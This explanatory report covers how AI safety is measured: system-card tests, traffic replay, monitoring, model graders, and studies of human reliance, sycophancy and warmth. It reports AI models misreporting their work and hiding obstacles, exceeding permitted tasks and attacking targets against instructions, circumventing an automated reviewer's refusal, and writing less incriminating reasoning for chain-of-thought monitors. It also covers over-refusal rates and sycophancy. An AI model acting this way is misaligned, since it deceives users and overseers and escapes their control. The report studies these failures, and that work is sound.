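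Testers can attack one safeguard or the whole product, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends both in its report on safeguards for advanced models. Testing one safeguard makes it easier to find the cause of a failure, while testing the whole product can reveal weaknesses that appear only when its parts interact.

### Replay of real traffic

In a replay, the developer gives a new model tasks that people have already given to an older one. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' Codex tasks with Astra and labelled any misbehaviour by severity. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards, argues in *GPT-5.6* that such results matter more than results on difficult prompts when the main concern is how often a problem occurs in practice, as with hateful text.

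OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model, in October 2026. In *OpenAI 公示 GPT-6.1 Terra 安全测试*, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports 22 serious flags in 48,690 tasks for the model, or 0.045%. These counts give a 95% interval of about 0.03% to 0.07%.

OpenAI's employees are not typical users, and OpenAI treats the replay mainly as evidence about its own internal use. The labels may also be unreliable, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour by examining the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than Sol did and was less likely to write anything incriminating there. Flags may therefore have fallen partly because misbehaviour was harder to see.

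That is probably not the whole explanation, because Astra also did better in tests of its actions. After Codex's automated reviewer refused an action, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra never did.

### Staged release and monitoring

A staged release gives a model to a small group before everyone else. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview in June, before general release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a longer sequence, in which a model moves from isolated research to employee use and then to the public, with a safety review before each step.

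Early users in a preview have real goals and may run into problems that no tester thought of. But employees and selected companies are unlikely to include a teenager in distress, and a small group can easily miss a rare failure. If a model fails once in 100,000 conversations, a preview of 20,000 conversations has only about an 18% chance of revealing it.

After release, developers can monitor all users. OpenAI checks all use of Astra with tools for signs that the model is acting against its instructions. Monitoring covers real use, but it counts only the cases the monitor flags. To estimate how many it misses, people have to review a random sample of unflagged conversations. If they found two harmful cases in a sample of 10,000, the monitor would have missed about 2,000 in a product with ten million unflagged conversations. Reviewers would have to read a great many private conversations to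 estimate this well.

### Why a single score misleads

A safeguard can block more harmful activity just by blocking more activity overall. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards blocked about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. It also acknowledged that the safeguards could interfere with harmless use, and it let users retry blocked prompts on a weaker model. The increase could come from better detection or from a lower threshold for blocking. The over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that are blocked, would help distinguish between the two.

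For this reason, OpenAI's standard tests have measured both the share of answers that are not unsafe and the share of harmless requests that the model answers.

Tests with single messages also miss failures that develop over a conversation. OpenAI's mental health tests for Astra use simulated users who respond to the model. The score is the share of the model's replies that follow the rules, so it can be high even if many long conversations contain an unsafe reply.

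Many tests in system cards leave out the filters and other safeguards around the model. This makes it easier to see what the model has learned, but the product may behave quite differently. In OpenAI's August tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.4% on sexual content, down from 97.0% for the previous ChatGPT model. The score does not include the effect of a separate safeguard that OpenAI added against graphic erotic content. Filters can also block harmless requests that the model would have answered, so a test without them may understate both how safe a product is and how often it blocks harmless requests.

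### Reading a table from the Astra system card

The Astra system card, published in September 2026, has a table of harmful mistakes in simulated office work. These are the results for two of the four models and some of the types of mistake:

| Mistake | GPT-5.6 Sol, model alone | GPT-5.6 Sol, with confirmation policy | Astra, model alone | Astra, with confirmation policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
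| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leaks of private data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

In the tests, the models worked in realistic email, messaging, browsing, project management and sales applications. Every task could be done safely, but OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files or accounts. The rates therefore don't predict how often Astra makes an unauthorized payment in a normal office.

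The confirmation policy instructs the model to ask the user before certain actions, such as making a purchase. OpenAI gives it to the model by default, so the columns with the policy are closer to what users get. Astra's advantage over Sol is much smaller in those columns. Sol made unauthorized transactions more than five times as often as Astra without the policy, but less than twice as often with it.

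OpenAI does not name a grader alongside the table. A program could check whether money had left an account, but a person or another model would have to judge whether the instructions authorized the payment.

OpenAI gives percentages without the number of tasks. Astra's 0.3% for service disruption could be one failure in 330 tasks or ten in 3,300. In the first case the true rate could be as high as 1.7%, and in the second it is unlikely to be above 0.6%. The rows also seem to cover different sets of tasks. Sol's rate for unauthorized transactions is 38.0%, but its overall rate is 18.8%, which would be impossible if both were shares of the same tasks. OpenAI probably counted each mistake only in tasks where it could happen.

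The table also doesn't show how often the models asked for confirmation unnecessarily. A model that asked before every step would do very well on this test, but its users would probably get tired of the requests and approve everything.

### Model graders

Developers test models on far more answers than people can read, so they usually have another model grade the answers. This model grader, or autograder, receives the conversation and the rules and decides whether the answer breaks the rules. To check the grader, the developer has people label a sample of answers and compares their labels with the grader's. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss-safeguard models, which classify text under written policies, in much the same way. It gave them several policies at once and counted a result as correct only if it matched the reference labels for every policy.

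Simple agreement can make a poor grader look good, because most answers are safe. Suppose people and a grader label the same 1,000 answers:

| | Grader: unsafe | Grader: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **People: unsafe** | 30 | 20 |
| **People: safe** | 20 | 930 |

They agree on 96% of the answers, but the grader missed 20 of the 50 unsafe ones. A grader that called everything safe would still agree with people 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

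- κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Here each side labels 5% of answers unsafe, so chance agreement is 90.5% (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95). Kappa is therefore about 0.58, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

If only 1% of a new model's answers were unsafe, most of the same grader's flags would be false alarms, as with a filter. The grader could also rank two models wrongly if one made mistakes that were harder to detect.

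Human labels are also imperfect. The clinicians disagreed about one in four of ChatGPT's answers, for example. A grader's agreement with one person means little unless we also know how often two people agree.

Grading can also reward answers for their length. OpenAI found that longer answers can score higher on HealthBench Professional, a test of questions from clinicians, because they have more chances to meet the marking criteria. It therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the deduction lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores almost three weeks after release because it had set up the earlier test wrongly.

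### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a major release planned for October, because internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests the model inaccurately reported what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user.

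Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved in another way, as it was less likely to stop before finishing a task. The two results may be connected. A persistent agent looks for ways around obstacles, but sometimes an obstacle is a limit that the user wants it to respect. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the right balance was hard to find.

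The decision is good evidence that internal tests can stop a launch even when a company has strong commercial reasons to go ahead. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI's standard is high enough, since outsiders would need to know the failure rates and the threshold to judge that.

OpenAI did release other models in the 6.1 series, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI says that GPT-6.1 Terra is more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within its task and admit what it couldn't do, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). But GPT-6.1 Terra looks less safe than newer models. In a test where several agents worked on code, it took unauthorized actions in 11 of 80 runs (13.75%), compared with 1.25% for GPT-6.1 Sol, IT之家 reports. Both comparisons can be right, so readers should check which baseline a developer has chosen.

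In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. In a section on "blocker deception", OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) says that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. A similar fault was one of the reasons OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra as similar on most other alignment tests. But it found that the new model resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) less well, and it changed which high-risk requests the model refuses.

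GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. The scores alone cannot show whether he is right, because a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would score the same as one that always behaves well. This is a good reason to keep monitoring models after release.

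### Outside scrutiny

Outside testers can reach different conclusions from the developer. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorized scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested both models in simulated security work and found the opposite. Astra attacked software suppliers without permission in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some runs, Astra continued after being told that anything not listed was off limits. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model may have detected it was in a simulation. The result suggests that OpenAI's own tests missed situations in which Astra was worse, but it does not show how often ChatGPT users would see such behaviour.

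In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and OpenAI acknowledged that Anthropic had found several areas for improvement.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compares whole companies. The institute collected evidence on nine developers up to June 3, 2026, from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

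The Index is more useful for comparing companies' policies and openness than for deciding which chatbot is safe. It includes some safety benchmarks, but also military use, whistleblower protection and whether a company answered the institute's survey. A parent cannot tell from OpenAI's C grade whether the alerts for teenagers work. The reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute published only their average, so readers can't see how far they disagreed. Small differences deserve little attention. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 below the C+ boundary.

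The reviewers' advice can still be specific enough to check. For example, they told OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before giving it to many employees. OpenAI introduced such tests for Astra after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to using embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. These evaluators could see the task counts and failed runs missing from a system card. Their value will depend on whether they can publish their findings without the company's approval. The pledges are voluntary, and the Index's reviewers criticized both companies for weakening earlier promises to pause development.

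A law is harder to abandon, and Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. OpenAI released new versions of Astra in September and November 2026, so a yearly audit would probably be better at checking how a company tests its models than at checking each model before release.

### What developers withhold

Developers have good reasons to keep some details of their tests private. Published test prompts may end up in training data, and later models will do well because they were trained on them. A description of a successful attack could help others repeat it. Test sets built from real conversations may also contain private information, even after the developer removes names.

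These reasons apply to the prompts and attacks, but hardly to the number of test cases, the type of grader, how often the grader agrees with people, or the over-refusal rate. An attacker would learn almost nothing from knowing whether a test had 57 conversations or 5,700. The Index's reviewers go further and want OpenAI to adopt measurable safety thresholds that outsiders can enforce. A precise threshold could encourage a company to train its models to pass one particular test, but an evaluator could check for that with a private set of questions.

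## How to measure whether people rely on AI appropriately

System cards report what a model does, but not whether its users can tell good answers from bad ones. To measure this, researchers give people questions with known answers, show them an AI system's advice on each, and record when they follow it.

### The advice experiment

In the standard experiment, a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice and then answers again. Psychologists first used this design to study human advisers and call it the judge-advisor system. The first answer shows what the person would have done without the AI. If researchers don't collect that answer, they can't tell whether someone who agrees with good advice recognized that it was good or already knew the answer.

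*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) asked 200 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 16 reviews, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's verdict and could then change their answer. Half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. Everyone earned €5.83 plus 12 cents for each correct answer.

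Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's advice can change how they behave. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) warn in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people may anchor on their first answer, and that many real decisions don't include this step. For example, few people write down a guess before asking a chatbot about a painkiller. The step may also make people more careful, and Marusich, Files and colleagues list it in *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts* among the techniques for making people think before they accept advice. An experiment that uses it may therefore find less overreliance than the same people would show outside the experiment.

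Studies can also show the AI's advice together with the question and record only the final answer. This is closer to ordinary use, but researchers can't tell whether the advice changed a person's answer or matched the one they already had in mind. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies. Twenty asked for an answer before showing the advice, and four used the simpler design, including some that used both.

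### Why questionnaires and behaviour can disagree

Many researchers also ask participants how much they agree with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI". These ratings can miss changes in how people use the AI's advice. In the hotel review experiment, average trust on a seven-point scale was almost the same with the highlighted words (4.40) as without them (4.45). But people who saw the highlights were more likely to correct a wrong first answer when the AI gave them the right one (39% compared with 30%).

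How much people say they trust or rely on AI is only loosely related to how they behave. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendation, so the reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* concludes from earlier studies that a drop in reported trust does not consistently lead to a matching change in reliance.

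One reason is that a questionnaire usually measures a general attitude, while an experiment records many separate decisions. Someone can trust a system and still reject an answer that looks wrong. People may also follow advice because they doubt their own answer or, as Wischnewski and colleagues note, want to save effort.

Questionnaires are also a weak test of whether trust is calibrated. According to Wischnewski and colleagues, researchers most often compare people's trust in a reliable system with their trust in an unreliable one. They count trust as calibrated if the reliable system gets the higher rating. But people can rank two systems correctly and still trust the worse one far too much, and nobody can say what rating on a seven-point scale would be right for a system that is 60% accurate. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring people's decisions instead, because they can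 compare each decision with the right answer.

### Overreliance and underreliance rates

The simplest measures of behaviour are two rates:

- Overreliance rate = wrong AI answers that people follow ÷ all wrong AI answers.
- Underreliance rate = right AI answers that people reject ÷ all right AI answers.

Researchers need to measure both overreliance and underreliance, but they often report only one. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance and 8 measured underreliance.

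In a hypothetical example of what can go wrong, users make 200 yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right in 140 of them. With only two possible answers, a user who rejects a wrong answer from the AI gets the decision right. The table compares the users' results with no extra help, with a warning that the AI makes mistakes, and with a tool that helps them spot wrong answers.

| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Correct decisions | Score |
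|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 126 of 140 (90%) | 42 of 60 (70%) | 126 + 18 = 144 | 72% |
| Warning | 105 of 140 (75%) | 30 of 60 (50%) | 105 + 30 = 135 | 67.5% |
| Tool | 126 of 140 (90%) | 24 of 60 (40%) | 126 + 36 = 162 | 81% |

The warning reduces overreliance from 70% to 50% but raises underreliance from 10% to 25%, and the score falls below the 70% that users would get by following every answer. Researchers who measured only overreliance would consider the warning a success. The tool reduces overreliance more than the warning does and leaves underreliance unchanged, so the score rises.

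The score gives every mistake the same weight, but mistakes often aren't equally harmful. The warning prevents 12 cases of overreliance and causes 21 of underreliance, so it is worth having if following a wrong answer does more than 1.75 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true of a question about painkillers, where following a wrong answer might lead to an overdose and rejecting a right one might only mean a call to the doctor.

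The overall share of advice that people follow is even less informative. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right 70% of the time and people follow 70% of its advice, their decisions can be right anywhere from 40% to 100% of the time, depending on which advice they follow.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

The rates above include cases in which the AI only confirmed what the person already thought. To measure the effect of the advice itself, Schemmer and colleagues count only cases in which the person's first answer and the AI's advice differ, and exactly one of them is right:

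- Relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance = cases in which the person keeps a right answer despite wrong advice ÷ all cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

The next table shows how the two methods classify the same decisions.

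| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Simple rates | Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |
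| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted |

The last row matters most for judging a product. If someone was already wrong before getting wrong advice, the AI failed to correct them but did not mislead them. The simple rate still counts this as overreliance.

In the hotel review experiment, relative AI reliance was 29.6% without the highlighted words and 38.9% with them. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without them and 69.5% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Schemmer and colleagues took the high self-reliance to mean that people were good at recognizing wrong advice.

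Their own figures suggest otherwise. Without the highlights, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 29.6% of the time when it was right and 28.1% of the time when it was wrong. They mostly kept their first answer either way, which produces high self-reliance even if people can't tell good advice from bad. With the highlights, they switched 38.9% and 30.6% of the time, so the gap grew from 1.5 points to 8.3. The highlights may have helped people tell good advice from bad, but each percentage has a standard error of about 3 points, so the change could easily be due to chance.

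Researchers should report the two measures together because they can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance. At least part of the effect was therefore that people accepted more of the AI's advice, both correct and incorrect.

For numerical answers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the AI's estimate:

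- Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's advice − first answer).

If someone guesses that a repair will cost $200, the AI estimates $300 and the person settles on $250, the weight they gave the advice is 0.5. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. A high weight isn't always good, since the advice may be bad. If the person and the AI are about equally accurate and make independent errors, the best weight is 0.5. To measure appropriate reliance, researchers have to compare the weight people give to good advice with the weight they give to bad advice.

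### Separating willingness from discrimination

Signal detection theory describes how well an observer, such as a radar operator, can distinguish a faint signal from noise. Applied to AI advice, it models a user as following an answer if it seems plausible enough. Right answers tend to seem more plausible than wrong ones, but not always. A user can therefore follow fewer wrong answers either by requiring every answer to seem more plausible before following it or by getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

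The theory measures these separately:

- Discrimination: d′ = z(share of right answers followed) − z(share of wrong answers followed).
- Reluctance to follow: c = −½ × [z(share of right answers followed) + z(share of wrong answers followed)].

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is about 1.28. A d′ of 0 means that the user cannot tell right answers from wrong ones at all. A higher c means that the user is less willing to follow any answer. These are the results for the 200 decisions:

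| | Discrimination (d′) | Reluctance (c) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.76 | −0.90 |
| Warning | 0.67 | −0.34 |
| Tool | 1.53 | −0.51 |

The warning makes users much more reluctant and, if anything, slightly worse at discrimination. The tool doubles their discrimination.

According to the theory, a warning could also have achieved little here. If it changed only users' willingness to follow the AI and left d′ at 0.76, users could score at most about 72.2%, by following 93% of the right answers and 77% of the wrong ones. They already scored 72% without help. To do noticeably better, they needed more information about which answers were wrong.

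*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a case in which a score for appropriate reliance rose with no sign that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong. Explanations raised the score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people rejected 37.7% of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, and the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart. When an AI is usually right, anything that makes people accept more of its advice will tend to raise their score.

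The formulas assume that the plausibility of right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width. They give no usable result when someone follows all or none of the right answers, or all or none of the wrong ones, because z is then infinite. This happens often when each person answers only 8 or 16 questions, so researchers have to adjust the figures or pool data from several people.

### The decision-theoretic benchmark

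All the measures described so far are applied in hindsight. If an answer has a 90% chance of being right, following it is usually sensible, but it still counts as overreliance if the answer turns out to be wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this can lead to contradictory conclusions. When people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, the result suggests that they should follow the advice more. But when researchers examine the individual mistakes, they often find that most came from following wrong advice, which suggests that people should follow it less.

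Guo and colleagues define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person chooses the AI's answer over their own. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker, who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and chooses the better bet. The comparison uses four scores:

- **Baseline:** the score of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher.
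- **Benchmark:** the score of the ideal decision-maker.
- **Same-rate benchmark:** the score of an ideal decision-maker who must choose the AI's answer as often as the real person does, but picks the best cases for it.
- **Actual score:** what the person achieves with the AI's advice.

The distance from the benchmark to the actual score then splits into two losses:

- Reliance loss = (benchmark − same-rate benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline).
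- Discrimination loss = (same-rate benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline).

Suppose a person scores 65% alone, the AI scores 70% alone, and an ideal decision-maker using both scores 85%. Combining the two can then add at most 15 points to the AI's score. The person scores 72% with the AI, which is 2 points better than the AI alone. An ideal decision-maker who followed the AI as often as the person did would score 83%. The person therefore loses 2 of the 15 points (13%) by following the AI at the wrong overall rate and 11 (73%) by following it in the wrong cases.

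Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations had not improved the results, and the original researchers suspected that the explanations had made people follow the AI too often. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed it too often but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from following the AI in the wrong cases, so simply making people trust it less would hardly have helped.

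The method can also show that an experiment was unsuitable. In an earlier hotel review study by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from their answers. No explanation or warning could have made the participants and the AI together much better than the AI alone.

The benchmark is hard to estimate. When every case is unique, as with written reviews, an ideal decision-maker fitted to the data in effect knows the right answers in advance. Guo and colleagues used this generous estimate for their main results and reached the same conclusions when they grouped similar cases. Even so, some of the discrimination loss may come from mistakes that no real person could have avoided.

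### When a person and an AI do better together

Complementary performance means that a person with AI advice does better than either would alone:

- Score of person with AI > the higher of (score of person alone, score of AI alone).

Complementary performance requires that the person and the AI make different mistakes and that the person has some way to recognize the AI's. Schemmer and colleagues explain that if the AI's errors are random, the best strategy is to follow whichever of the two is more accurate on average. Their participants did not achieve complementary performance. Those who saw the highlighted words scored 53.9% alone and 56.3% with advice, not a significant difference.

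That result is typical. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Each experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis expresses the differences as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

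| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |

AI advice helped people considerably, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The last two rows fit the idea that the main problem is telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. People who are better than the AI at a task can probably recognize many of its mistakes, while people who are worse at it will often reject right answers. People and AI together did worse than the better of the two in decision-making tasks. In creative tasks, such as writing text, the average effect was positive but not statistically significant, and there were far fewer results.

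These experiments predate current models. As models improve, AI alone will beat people on more tasks, so complementary performance may become rarer unless people also get better at spotting errors. The newer review by Raees and Papangelis, which does not calculate an average effect, also found mixed results from attempts to improve reliance. Seven studies found a positive influence on appropriate reliance, five found a negative one, and six found no clear effect.

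The comparison that matters depends on who is deciding. A hospital that could automate a task needs to know whether adding a person improves on the AI alone. The woman with the painkillers has to decide for herself whether to take a second pill, so the useful comparison for her is between her judgement with and without the chatbot.

### How well the experiments represent real use

Researchers often show participants a much higher share of wrong AI answers than the AI would normally give. The AI in the hotel review experiment was 86% accurate, and at that rate each person would have seen only about two wrong answers in 16 reviews, too few to measure overreliance well. Schemmer and colleagues therefore chose reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, with wrong AI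 answers to four of them.

But a measure can seem to work or not depending on how often the AI is wrong. The next table applies the same hypothetical warning to AI systems of different accuracy, assuming that users follow the same shares of right and wrong answers as before.

| AI's accuracy | Score without warning | Score with warning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 72% | 67.5% |
| 95% | 87% | 74% |

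The warning raises users' scores only if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. It would therefore look useful in an experiment with an AI that is right half the time, but it would lower users' scores by 13 points in a product that is right 95% of the time. Researchers can correct for this by recalculating the score for a realistic error rate, if they report both the overreliance and the underreliance rate. Changes in behaviour are harder to correct for. People who rarely see an error will probably check less, as Bainbridge's operators did, so their overreliance rate may be higher in real use.

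Experiments may also exaggerate overreliance because the stakes are low. A participant who stands to gain 12 cents has little reason to read a review twice. Raees and Papangelis report that people are less likely to overrely when the benefit of a correct answer clearly justifies the effort. Serious topics are also rare in this research. Only two of the 96 publications Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed were about medicine.

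Most experiments also last a single session, often without feedback. In the hotel review study, participants did not learn during the 16 main reviews whether they had been right. People who use a product for months find out about some of its mistakes and can adjust. Marusich and colleagues describe evidence that people react more strongly to a system's failures than to its successes, and that these reactions weaken with experience. A single-session experiment could therefore measure people's trust while it is still changing.

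Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices as participants and seven used a simulated AI. Novices are poor substitutes for radiologists or judges, but reasonable participants in research on consumer chatbots, whose users are often laypeople too.

A harder problem for chatbots is that nearly all these measures assume an answer is simply right or wrong. The reply about the painkillers identified a pill, suggested a dose and warned against a combination, and a user could sensibly accept one part and check another. Researchers could score each claim separately, but they would also need to record what people do before deciding. Someone who checks an answer before following it has relied on the AI quite differently from someone who follows it at once, even though both would get the same score. Villavicencio and colleagues recorded some of this checking by letting participants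 search the web or open links and noting whether they did.

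## How an assistant's tone changes trust

A person's clear and confident writing is some evidence that they know the subject, but a language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong. Fluent wording can therefore make users more willing to follow both right and wrong answers without helping them tell the two apart, unless the wording expresses the model's real uncertainty.

Friendly wording could work the same way. Sycophancy is a more serious problem because it changes the content of the answer as well as its style. Researchers first measured it as agreement with false statements, such as a user's claim that Nice is the capital of France. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies a broader form called social sycophancy, in which a model approves of the user's actions, views or self-image. For example, a model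 that answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you" flatters the user while contradicting them.

### How flattery affects people in a conflict

The paper, published in *Science* in March 2026, first compares 11 models with people. Cheng and colleagues gave the models 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Another model judged whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

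People endorsed 39% of the actions in the requests for advice. The Reddit posts all came from people the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human endorsement rate there was 0% by design. The models sided with the poster in 51% of those cases and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This is probably a gap in percentage points, although the wording suggests a ratio. A ratio is impossible for the Reddit posts, where the human rate is zero, and 49 is about the average of the three reported differences (48, 51 and 47). For the requests for advice, the 48% difference would put the models at 87% if it means points and at about 58% if it is a ratio. The models included GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, so the rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

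The findings about effects on people should stay current longer. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, an AI expressed approval to some participants and disapproval to others. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum, in which readers had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own past. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The table gives the ratings after approval relative to those after disapproval.

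| Experiment | Feeling of being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or neutral style (804 people) | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply supposedly from a person or an AI (801 people) | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat of eight turns (800 people) | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

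Participants' letters to the other person fit these ratings. After criticism, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% after flattery. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the difference.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap could come from criticism making people doubt themselves, so we can't tell from these results how much flattery alone affected them. All the participants lived in the United States, and most measures concern what people intended after a single session.

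People nevertheless preferred the flattering AI. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the first and third experiments they were 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions. They trusted its competence 6% to 8% more and its integrity 6% to 9% more. In the imagined conflicts, where outsiders had agreed that the participant was wrong, people therefore trusted the worse adviser more. Many described the flattering AI as objective, fair or honest.

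A human-like style mattered much less than agreement. In the first experiment, a warm and informal style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and no significant overall effect on their trust. In the second, people trusted a reply more when they thought a person had written it, but thinking an AI had written it did not measurably weaken its influence on them. Labelling text as AI-written may therefore lower trust without reducing reliance.

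### Five models trained to sound warmer

A warm style can be harmful even if agreement causes most of the harm. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), published in *Nature* in April, found that training a model to sound warm can make its answers less accurate.

They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style while preserving their meaning and accuracy. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o. Each model answered the same test questions before and after training.

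| Subject of the questions | Rise in wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 percentage points |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| General knowledge | 4.9 points |

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate on plain questions by 7.4 percentage points on average, less than the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

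Some of the errors were evasions that a worried reader could easily mistake for a yes. The Oxford Internet Institute's research summary, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

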